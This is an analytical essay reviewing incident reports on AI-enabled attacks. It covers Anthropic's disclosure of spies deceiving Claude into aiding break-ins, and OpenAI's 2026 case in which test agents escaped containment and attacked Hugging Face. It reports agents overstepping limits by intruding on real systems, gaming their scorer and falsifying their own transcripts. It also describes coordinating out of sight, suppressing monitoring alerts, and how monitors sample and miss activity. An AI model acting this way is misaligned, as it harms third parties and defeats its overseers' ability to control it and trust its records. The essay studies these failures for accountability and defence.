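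SC Media estimated that the attacks succeeded against roughly 10 to 17 per cent of the targets and noted that this could reflect either good defences or the limits of the method. Deciding between those explanations would require knowing how often a similar group succeeds without AI. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that "we still don't know which tasks were truly accelerated by AI". Anthropic's evidence supports the claim that Claude let a few people attempt much more, but it does not show how many of the break-ins depended on Claude.

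### When the alarm went off

In its November report, Anthropic admitted that the attackers went undetected long enough to launch their campaign. Graham said that Anthropic detected it within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity, when one of its automated systems triggered a human investigation. He named two kinds of system, classifiers and YARA rules (which search for patterns typical of malicious software), but did not say which one triggered the investigation.

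Detection took two weeks from the first confirmed attack, not counting any earlier preparation. That is slow against a tool that could get from a first scan to a foothold in one to four hours, though it may be a respectable time for catching spies. A reviewer would want to see the classifier scores from those early days and check whether weaker flags went unread. Anthropic has not published the scores, so outsiders can't tell whether a lower threshold would have raised the alarm sooner.

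Once reviewers know what an attack looks like, they need to search for it in other accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) shows why this is difficult. It matches the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 and had used 30 techniques, against a median of 16, but several accounts that Anthropic considered low-risk had used more than 30.

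A search for accounts with a similar number of techniques would therefore turn up many of the wrong people. According to Guru and colleagues, GTG-1002 was unusual because its software chained the steps together with little human help, and the catalogue has no entries for that. Anthropic says it is developing ways to detect such behaviour directly. Anthropic devised the score, which adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential damage, so a score of 100 does not measure uplift alone.

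The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the year to 56 per cent in the second. The analysis acknowledges that better detection may explain part of the rise, and it included only accounts whose activity could be described in enough detail. Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

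In November 2025, Anthropic suggested that the case probably reflected what was happening on other companies' models. It had less support for this suggestion because it could see activity only on its own models. The other companies would have to check theirs, and Graham testified that Anthropic had taken steps to share technical evidence with other leading AI developers so that they could.

### Three labels for the same facts

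The word "threat" describes what the group did but not why it succeeded. The same facts fit all the main classes of cause:

| Class | Supporting facts | Repairs it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | A well-resourced group deceived the model and hid its identity | Ban the accounts, warn the targets, tell the authorities and other developers |
| Model | Claude had extensive training to avoid harmful behaviour, and still helped with the break-ins | Make Claude harder to deceive, or stop relying on its judgement for such work |
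| Classifier | The alarm came up to two weeks after the first confirmed attack | Detect sustained attacks earlier and block dangerous requests |

The model may not deserve blame, because security professionals make very similar requests when a client hires them to test its defences. A model that refused them all would be useless to defenders, and one that sees only part of an operation may have no good way to tell an attack from a test. But Claude collected passwords and sorted stolen data for intelligence value over several days, so a reviewer should ask whether it had enough information to suspect an attack. Outsiders cannot tell whether Claude missed the warning signs or noticed them and carried on, which is the problem Ezell and colleagues had with Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic's transcripts might settle this, but its report includes none.

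In its report, Anthropic wrote mostly about the attackers, whom it repeatedly described as having manipulated Claude. It covered its own response in three short paragraphs. Anthropic said it had improved its cyber classifiers and begun building prototypes of early-detection systems, which suggests it did not think its existing detection was good enough. It did not mention any change to Claude's training.

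Anthropic later added safeguards outside the model to address how easily it could be misled. Guru and colleagues report that by June 2026 the company was blocking prohibited requests in real time on its most capable models, and using a verification programme for riskier requests that defenders might also make. This division of labour is sensible because Anthropic can check who a customer is, which Claude cannot do from the text it reads.

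### Whether to publish the evidence

Security researchers complained most about the lack of indicators of compromise in Anthropic's report. These are traces, such as the internet address of an attacker's server or the fingerprint of a malicious file, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote on LinkedIn that in terms of actionable intelligence "there's nothing in the report". The Stack quoted a consultant who rated it "90% Flex 10% Value". BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information about the attacks and got no answer. One critic it quoted suspected that Anthropic had left the indicators out to avoid being challenged.

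Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others it had information-sharing agreements with. "It's just not something that we wanted to share with the general public," he told CyberScoop.

There are good reasons to withhold some details. The prompts that deceived Claude could help the next attacker, and stolen files or internal addresses could identify the victims. An attacker who sees a server on a public list will also stop using it. But by November GTG-1002 must have realised that it had lost its Claude accounts, so keeping its old server addresses secret probably gained little. If they had been published, a chemical company without a sharing agreement could have searched its records for connections from those servers in September.

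Beaumont also argued that the techniques were off the shelf and that existing detections would recognise them, which weakens the critics' case. If he was right, a well-defended organisation lost less from the missing indicators than he implied. The indicators would still have helped it find out whether this group had attacked it, and given outsiders some way to check the attribution. Once it had warned the victims, Anthropic could have published the addresses and kept the prompts private.

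Easterly asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failures as well as addresses, so that defenders could learn how the operation worked. Publishing the failures would have been relatively safe and would have helped readers judge the claim about how much of the work Claude did.

### How Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack

Anthropic originally wrote in its post that Claude had made "thousands of requests per second". The next day the company changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is a far lower rate. At three requests a second, for example, 5,000 requests would take nearly half an hour instead of one second.

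The error mattered because Anthropic treated the speed of the requests as proof that Claude was working autonomously. Several requests a second is still too fast for a person to type. But an ordinary scanning program can also work at that speed, so the rate shows only that software was sending the requests. Anthropic needed its other evidence, such as the content of Claude's work, to show that the model was making decisions.

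Anthropic corrected the post quickly and clearly, quoting the wrong wording beside the right one. But it put the correction at the bottom of the post, where someone who had read the original the day before was unlikely to see it.

Other exaggerations did not come from that mistake. CyberScoop's article opened by reporting that Anthropic had claimed breaches at 30 or more organisations, but 30 was about the number targeted. At the December hearing, Representative Josh Brecheen said that such campaigns could now run with "little to no human interaction". Anthropic had reported several human decisions in each campaign, but people remembered the phrase it had used to advertise the attack, "without substantial human intervention".

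### What changed in the 2026 report

Anthropic's report of September 2026 is much more detailed. It runs to 154 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, though it covers many operations across seven kinds of harm. It lists indicators for several hacking cases, including server addresses and domains that the attackers controlled. WDBO, an American radio station, says the report also includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. One of the cases with indicators involves a Russian espionage group, so Anthropic evidently no longer thinks that a state's involvement rules out publishing them.

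The company also explains more of its reasoning. It looks for signs that AI increased an attack's speed, scale and depth. It links the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, a name from earlier public reporting that other researchers can check. It describes individual operators in a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also credits an outside investigative group with the tip that led it to the account used in an influence operation in the Central African Republic.

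The report is less clear about who received a notice. Its introduction says Anthropic shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", much the same phrase as in 2025. Anthropic adds that it worked with victims to repair the damage in the case of criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of those criminals had taken data from about 200 customers of a single software company, and the account of the case does not say whether anyone told the customers.

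## OpenAI's own review of the Hugging Face break-in (July 2026)

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to, whereas in Anthropic's case spies had deceived Claude into helping them break into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and took login details for several internal services.

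OpenAI had been measuring how well its models could hack, using a test called ExploitGym. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, running with reduced safeguards. Internal Model 1, a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, did most of the damage.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 38-page technical report on the incident. It covers the agents' actions in detail, sometimes minute by minute, but gives far less space to the many things OpenAI's staff had noticed beforehand.

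### Six weeks of warnings

OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

- 12 May: During a training run, an agent leaves a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a missing file. Others find such notes and begin to write their own.
- About 26 May: Agents that should have no internet access reach the internet. An internal team notices this and the messages.
- 27 June: A security tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym run whose agents are using the shared service as a message board. On-call staff advise that the run need not stop.
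- 4 July: The agents' heavy activity brings the service down.
- 5 July: Responders discover that someone has taken administrator control of the service, and they open a security incident.
- 7 July: After repairs, OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations.
- 8 July: Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board.
- 11 to 13 July: Agents break into Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
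- 17 July: OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether its own data are affected.
- 19 July: A security tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds the link and informs Hugging Face.
- 21 July: OpenAI discloses its part in public.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Staff notice messages and internet access (about 26 May) | Agents first obtain data from Hugging Face's servers (11 July) | About 46 days |
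| Alert about the ExploitGym run (27 June) | The same | 14 days |
| Evaluations resume (7 July) | Agents reach the internet again (8 July) | About a day |
| Break-in begins (11 July) | OpenAI's security tool raises an alert (19 July) | 8 days |
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion (16 July) | OpenAI finds the link (20 July) | 4 days |
| OpenAI finds the link (20 July) | Public disclosure (21 July) | 1 day |

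The serious delays all came before OpenAI understood what its agents had done. Once it did, it told the victim the same day and the public a day later, which is fast.

OpenAI was also somewhat lucky to find the link when it did. The alert of 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network. While investigating it, staff found login details for Hugging Face among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face then confirmed that an intruder had taken some of the same login details. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, so they might have discovered the link themselves.

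### Who knew about the message board

Responders identified the message board on 27 June. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 July the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know the board existed or see the significance of the agents' communication. Two groups of staff had seen the messages, one in late May and one on 27 June, but the people who handled the outage apparently had not heard from either group.

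Those leaders responded sensibly to the problem they thought they had. They blocked the flaw the agents had used, withdrew a shared password and rebuilt the service. The rebuild wiped the message board as a side effect, but agents had a new one running within two days of the restart.

In a later page of updates, *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI explains that it first understood the break-in mainly as a security issue and only afterwards as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. Much the same seems to have happened on 5 July, when classifying the cause too early led to a repair that lasted about a day. A patch can fix a flaw in a service, but a model that has learned to look for ways out will then look for another one, so somebody has to stop the model.

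OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post published alongside the report, mentions what staff saw in late May and the incident of 5 July. It omits the alert of 27 June, after which responders examined a run and let it continue. The report's table of key events lists dozens of things the agents did in those months but leaves out both the alert and the staff's observation in May. The report covers the decision of 27 June, probably the most important one in the whole story, in one sentence on page 8.

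OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the post it wrote that they "should have". Only the second wording admits a fault. Metz and Stone quoted the first in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, so many readers will have seen only that.

Neither document explains why the on-call staff thought a similar run could continue two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, which should be the first question to answer in a blameless review. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning from the models and none from employees. The post does quote the agents' chain of thought at length, including what one wrote just before the attack, but it contains nothing from the staff.

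One possible reason is that ExploitGym tests hacking, so an alert about behaviour that looks like hacking may have seemed to show only that the test was working. If so, reminding responders to be more careful would not help much. They would need a written description of what agents in a hacking test may and may not attack.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI traces the agents' behaviour mainly to training, which had sometimes reinforced reward hacking. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate software without access to the original. It got hold of the original anyway, copied it and received a positive reward. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1 and found that such probing of forbidden systems had increased during the run.

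OpenAI had also trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents. Persistence is useful when another attempt might fix a failing program, but on a task with no solution, it leads an agent to use up the permitted methods and then try ones that aren't permitted. The longer the agents reasoned, the more likely they were to join the message board.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent), so agents had many chances to get stuck. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved.

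This is good evidence that the trouble was concentrated where agents were stuck. It does not prove that the 198 tasks are impossible, although ExploitGym's creators had warned that some might be. Removing them would not have solved the whole problem either, because in May an agent had tried to break out while working on a spreadsheet exercise that linked to files it could not open.

According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already worked out the required answer by cheating. They then read in the public description of ExploitGym that the grader would also check how they had found it, and they carried on attacking Hugging Face partly to satisfy this check. But OpenAI's own version of the grader did not include the check, so continuing the attack did not raise their scores.

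Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, and two co-authors found that the July test gave an agent the same failing mark whether it admitted defeat or got caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report by Fortune. If a success earns 1 point, a failure earns 0, and cheating goes unnoticed 10 per cent of the time, then cheating earns 0.1 points on average and admitting defeat earns 0. If getting caught lost the agent a point, cheating would average 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and an agent seeking a high score would do better to admit defeat.

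OpenAI plans to change the same calculation by rewarding models that recognise a broken task and stop. If stopping earns 0.2 points, a model scores higher by stopping than by using a cheat worth 0.1. But models may then also score higher by stopping on tasks that are merely hard. Graders would have to know which tasks are broken, and nobody seems to be sure about the 198.

### Several causes and no attacker

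No hostile person sent the agents, so the incident has no threat cause. Hugging Face could reasonably assume at first that someone had. The other causes are easier to identify than in most cases because OpenAI kept detailed records.

The model's role in causing the break-in is clear. OpenAI had asked the agents to exploit test software, and they attacked a company instead. The records also show that some agents recognised the problem. Ezell and colleagues could not establish this for Microsoft's Copilot. According to OpenAI, one agent wrote in its chain of thought, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused, but resumed after another agent posted a go-ahead. Others refused to take part. Evidently, training had taught the model that such attacks were not allowed but had not made it reliably avoid them.

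OpenAI had deliberately switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, which counts as a system cause. The choice was defensible, because a test with the classifiers on would measure the classifiers as well as the model. But this does not justify the lack of monitoring, because a monitor that only reads the chain of thought and alerts a person does not lower a model's score. OpenAI already had such monitors for many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but did not run them on these evaluations. It explained that its monitoring had focused more on internal coding than on research.

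OpenAI stresses that its commercial products have further protections. It found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses in production. The report credits ChatGPT's set-up in one place and that of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, in another, and it calls the experiments preliminary. The result may reassure customers, but it is weak evidence of how the next research model will behave, because staff will again want to test that model without those instructions.

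The test environment was itself a system cause. Agents that were supposed to work alone shared a service and a password, and OpenAI relied on that service to keep them off the internet. Hugging Face's systems also had flaws, and some of its users had left their login details exposed online. Hugging Face can repair these contributing factors, but they do not make it responsible for an attack by someone else's agents.

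The response failure may have made the model's behaviour worse as well as leaving it uncontained. OpenAI was still training new research models in May and June, when the unintended message board and internet access were available. It later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply during one of the training runs for Internal Model 1. If the team that noticed the activity in late May had been able to stop the training, the model might have had less practice at what it did in July.

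OpenAI describes the break-in as the result of "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistence and messages from other agents. This is hard to accept given OpenAI's own timeline. The same three factors had combined in May and also led to forbidden internet access. Agents used exposed Hugging Face accounts that month too, though OpenAI believes that activity was unrelated. By 7 July, OpenAI as a company had enough information to expect another escape, even if nobody could have predicted the exact break-in.

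### Whether the new rules would have stopped it

OpenAI's most concrete remedy is to set time limits for responding to worrying activity. It aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting such activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Applying these limits to the warnings OpenAI had is a fair way to judge them.

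| Warning | What happened | What the new rules would require |
|---|---|---|
| Late May: staff notice messages and internet access | The news did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage | Escalation, under criteria that OpenAI was still writing in August |
| 27 June: security alert | Staff confirmed the activity and let the run continue | A pause, if the alert counts as severe |
| 5 July: security incident | Evaluations resumed two days later | Approval from someone with the authority to restart them |
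| 19 July: security alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff began to stop the runs at 17:37 | A pause by about 13:00, if the alert counts as severe |

On 19 July the rule would have made a difference, because agents began to collect secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems at 14:43, nearly three hours before staff started to stop the runs. It would also have been fast enough for the break-in, in which the agents took almost 13 hours to go from one server to controlling several groups of servers.

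It is less certain that the new rule would have required responders to pause the run on 27 June. The alarm was not false, so they should have paused it if the rule covered the alert. But OpenAI wrote the rule for alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors, and this one came from an ordinary security tool. Whether the deadline applied would also depend on the definition of "severe". If staff had rated the alert as routine, as they in effect did at the time, it would not have.

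To close this gap, OpenAI promises to clarify who may pause or end a run, who coordinates notices to affected parties and who approves a restart. This is the right list, since the report doesn't reveal who approved the 7 July restart or whether anyone had to. But in August the promise was still unfulfilled and included no named role or date. Several other items under "Changes made" are things that OpenAI "is developing", including tools to halt evaluations across the company.

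Sam Altman said that OpenAI had temporarily moved a quarter of its product engineers to work only on security, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training, delayed its largest planned run, and required chain-of-thought monitoring for its more capable models whenever they train or take tests with tools. These measures took time and money, which makes them more convincing than the company's promises.

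### The alarm that would have sounded

In August OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running in July, but it offered no test that outsiders could examine. On 29 October it published the result of a test in which it replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors in place. The monitors raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that no independent party has published a check of this result.

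The figure of 30 hours is a little puzzling. According to the August report, agents were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained data from Hugging Face's servers, so an alarm half an hour after their return would have come roughly three days before the break-in. OpenAI may have counted from a later escape, on the night of 9 July, which would fit the figure better. If so, the replay doesn't show whether the monitors would have caught the agents' return to the internet two days earlier.

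A replay is also an easy test for monitors that have already been improved to recognise the kinds of behaviour being replayed. OpenAI made such improvements during its investigation, and if the system in the replay included them, good results were to be expected. It would be more informative to know how well the monitors detect misbehaviour that their designers haven't seen, and how many false alarms they raise on an ordinary day.

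The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* quotes the company's belief that the warning "would have given our responders time to interrupt the activity". The warning would have given them time, but on 27 June responders had two weeks and did not interrupt anything, so the company's claim depends on the new rules as much as on the new monitors.

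A real escape in September provides better evidence. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the escape within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days. Human review began much sooner than in July, but this is one case, and any escape the monitors missed would not appear in the record.

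OpenAI has a partial answer to that problem. According to Diario TI, its cheapest monitors scan everything and send a more thorough reviewer any suspicious material, plus a random 5 per cent of what they classify as harmless. A transcript that they wrongly clear therefore has a 1 in 20 chance of reaching the reviewer. If 60 agents do the same thing and the monitors clear them all, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95 per cent. The method therefore works much better against a crowd of agents like the one in July than against an agent acting alone.

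There are reasons not to rely too heavily on monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, tested OpenAI's safety systems for three weeks and found weaknesses, according to РБК-Украина's *ИИ может взломать систему изнутри*. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as California's attorney general later pointed out in a lawsuit.

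### What Hugging Face told its users

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion three days after it ended. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) told users that an autonomous system of AI agents had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials. The company had found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. It said it had not finished assessing whether the incident affected customers' or partners' data.

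This was a good early statement because it told users what they most needed to know, that the public files appeared safe, and separated what the company knew from what it did not. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reports that Hugging Face also admitted it had not established which model was behind the agents. That was better than guessing, since a guess could well have been wrong.

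Its promise to contact affected parties directly "as required" was weaker, because that could mean contacting only those it was legally obliged to tell. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* reports that Hugging Face later confirmed the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The owners of those datasets needed individual notices whatever the law required, because they could not learn from a public post that their data was among the five.

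Hugging Face's investigators wanted an AI model to help them analyse the records of the attack, but the commercial models they tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Few review guides anticipate this problem. The investigators turned to GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, which also kept the stolen passwords in the records inside the company. SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that Hugging Face now advises others to choose and test such a model before they need it.

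With its help they reconstructed more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, a figure that Elastic, a security software company, also gives. Hugging Face published the resulting forensic account on 27 July, 30 days before OpenAI's report. OpenAI had a larger job, since it had to explain the agents' training and search millions of records.

Hugging Face corrected mistakes in the forensic account. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company revised the stated length of the attack and the description of the datasets. On 30 July it clarified that ExploitGym's maintainers had played no part in OpenAI's tests, and it softened a claim about stolen answers to one about apparent connections. The correction about the maintainers mattered most, because an inaccurate review can harm people who had nothing to do with the incident.

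### How OpenAI's account changed

In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the break-in to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". The wording suggested that the second model would be released to customers, but a week later OpenAI described it as an internal prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI added that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face.

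The August report says that on 19 July another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's next flagship, Astra, used material the earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator control of the shared service. The July statement remains true, because this happened inside OpenAI's network and the model's later training differed from Astra's. But a customer who had read that statement might have thought the problem was limited to one unusual prototype.

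OpenAI handled corrections better than Anthropic did. OpenAI put dated updates at the top of the original post and left the old text below, so readers could see at once that the account had changed and compare the versions.

The original text could still mislead readers. OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The team did discover the activity in OpenAI's own network, but Hugging Face had detected, stopped and announced the break-in before OpenAI realised that its agents were involved. OpenAI also left the earlier warnings out of its July statements. It must have known on 21 July about the security incident it had opened on 5 July, and mentioning that incident would have shown readers that the break-in followed an earlier failure of the same environment.

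The update of 28 July disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on four other services, two of them to support the attack. OpenAI promised to keep notifying the owners of the services. The people whose accounts were used are also affected, but they may not find out unless the services tell them. The same is true of the owners of the Hugging Face accounts that agents used in May, and OpenAI's report does not mention notifying them.

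### The review that OpenAI postponed

OpenAI limited its August report to technical lessons. It wrote that it was separately continuing to review how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing, and that this work would lead to further improvements. One would expect that review to explain why the late May observation was not taken further, what the on-call staff thought on 27 June and who restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

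As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the review. Its October publication dealt with monitoring. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that another, on 18 November, described stronger safeguards in training, testing and release. The company may have finished the review and kept it internal, which would be normal for most businesses. But OpenAI has named weaknesses in its response as one of the causes of the incident, and its public account does not explain them.

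Publication has probably become less likely because California sued OpenAI over the incident on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's choice to test dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight. A candid account of ignored warnings would help him prove that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI faces the same difficulty in the Raine case.

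The lawsuit also raises the question of how many other incidents the public has not heard about. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes from the company's own reports and does not mean there were 80 confirmed attacks. Only 27 of the incidents are public, according to a summary of the complaint by SGGP, which cites NBC. Many may have been harmless, but having so many makes it harder to call one of them a rare confluence of events.

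OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he also pointed to the company's detailed reports and new safeguards. The reports are indeed more detailed than most companies would publish about a failure like this. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

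At a New York Times conference in November, Altman called the incident a complete mistake but rejected the state's description of it. Infobae reports that he defended "iterative deployment", the policy of releasing models in stages because some risks appear only in real use. That policy has little bearing on this case, because OpenAI never deployed Internal Model 1 and the risks appeared in its own test environment, where staff saw them more than six weeks before Hugging Face did.

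## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, published their own report on the break-in on 26 August 2026, the same day OpenAI published its technical report. OpenAI had invited the three into its offices to study what its agents did, what they wrote to one another and why they joined the attack.

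A company that reviews its own failure picks the evidence, interprets it and decides how much to publish. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, improved on this by getting OpenAI to supply far more evidence than it had first selected and by reaching a different view of the agents' motive. They had much less say over which questions they could ask and what the public could read.

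### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators worked on these terms:

- Time: six days on OpenAI's premises, in three visits between 29 July and 16 August.
- Period: OpenAI set it as 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later.
- Evidence: about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' chain of thought, more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another, and conversations with nine researchers.
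- Models: they could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not Internal Model 1, the research model chiefly responsible. OpenAI said its own researchers could no longer use that model either.
- Money: no payment, but free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.
- Publication: OpenAI could redact any non-public information, except a general description of the scope and terms.

The original plan was a single two-day visit. The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon added about 200 more, which staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On 3 August the investigators asked for a broader collection but offered to publish without it if they could describe the gap. OpenAI accepted because gathering the data would take a lot of time.

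On their second visit, the investigators tested how much of the attack they could see. Of 100 messages they took at random, 15 concerned the attack, and they could find the senders of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the collection held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board.

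A company can select misleading evidence without meaning to, because the agents that did the most conspicuous things are the easiest to find. If the investigators had stopped after two days, they would have based their account on less than a third of the attack. They had no power to demand the remaining evidence, but they could tell the public that it was missing, and OpenAI probably preferred a report without that warning.

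### What 1,200 agents did

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym tasks. About 1,200 of them found the main message board, and between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) put the number of agents on the board in the thousands, which is too high.

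The investigators found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it. Many wrote in their chain of thought that Hugging Face was outside their assignment. One acknowledged this, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering, although the same agent had found the stolen login details that made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

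The agents also divided the work. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others that had nearly used up their budgets agreed to run experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that the rest could learn from the results. A reviewer who read only one agent's transcript would find much of this behaviour senseless.

Hardly any agents considered warning a person. A search of all the transcripts found at most six that did, and none that tried. Some noted that they had no user to tell but did not look for another way to warn someone. OpenAI could give agents a way to report such things, but it would have to tell them about it in their instructions.

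The investigators also could not fully explain how the attack ended. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. The investigators think some external process killed the runs, but they do not know which process or why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The attack may therefore have lost most of its strength by luck, and OpenAI is in the best position to find out.

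### Whether the agents wanted answers

OpenAI reported in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents went there mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal solutions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents could produce the answer to any task.

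OpenAI's August report comes closer to this view, since it says the agents carried on partly to satisfy a check on how they had found their answers, which OpenAI's scorer did not in fact include. The remaining difference is over how much weight to give each motive. To measure this, the investigators had an AI model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and note every motive they expressed:

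| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or other agents' transcripts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model classified about 60 agents as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and they found the two motives hard to tell apart. If 15 of the agents in the scorer group belonged in the other group, the two motives would be equally common.

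But the conclusion has support besides this count. An agent that can already produce the answer has little reason to steal it. Many agents were also convinced that their task had no legitimate solution, so they had no reason to expect to find one at Hugging Face.

The remedy depends on why the agents attacked. If agents attack to steal answers, a developer should keep the answers from them, for instance by using fresh test questions and removing solutions from public datasets. Those measures would have done little here, because the agents could work out the answers themselves. The developer instead has to protect the scorer and the records it relies on, and give agents a better option than faking success when a task is impossible.

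One obvious fix is to check how an agent got its answer. Without such a check, OpenAI's scorer would have accepted answers obtained by cheating. But the agents began to tamper with their records because they expected this check, so a developer that adds one should first make sure that agents cannot access the records.

Removing the impossible tasks would help too, but there may be more of them than OpenAI's figures suggest. The investigators cite an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, but only 22 per cent of the tasks had never been solved by OpenAI's models. If the estimate also holds for tasks, models must have "solved" some of the impossible ones in an unintended way, and removing only the unsolved tasks would leave those in the test.

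### Records that the agents had altered

Wijk and colleagues did not discover until their third visit that some agents had found a way to make their transcripts show one command while a different one ran. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, just over 7 per cent, contained such false entries.

All the false entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators argue that if agents had progressed to hiding serious actions, there would also be cases in between, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because AI models did most of the searching. An earlier search for deception had missed the false entries, and the later one still missed those made by the agent that had set up the message board, so the true number is probably higher than 96.

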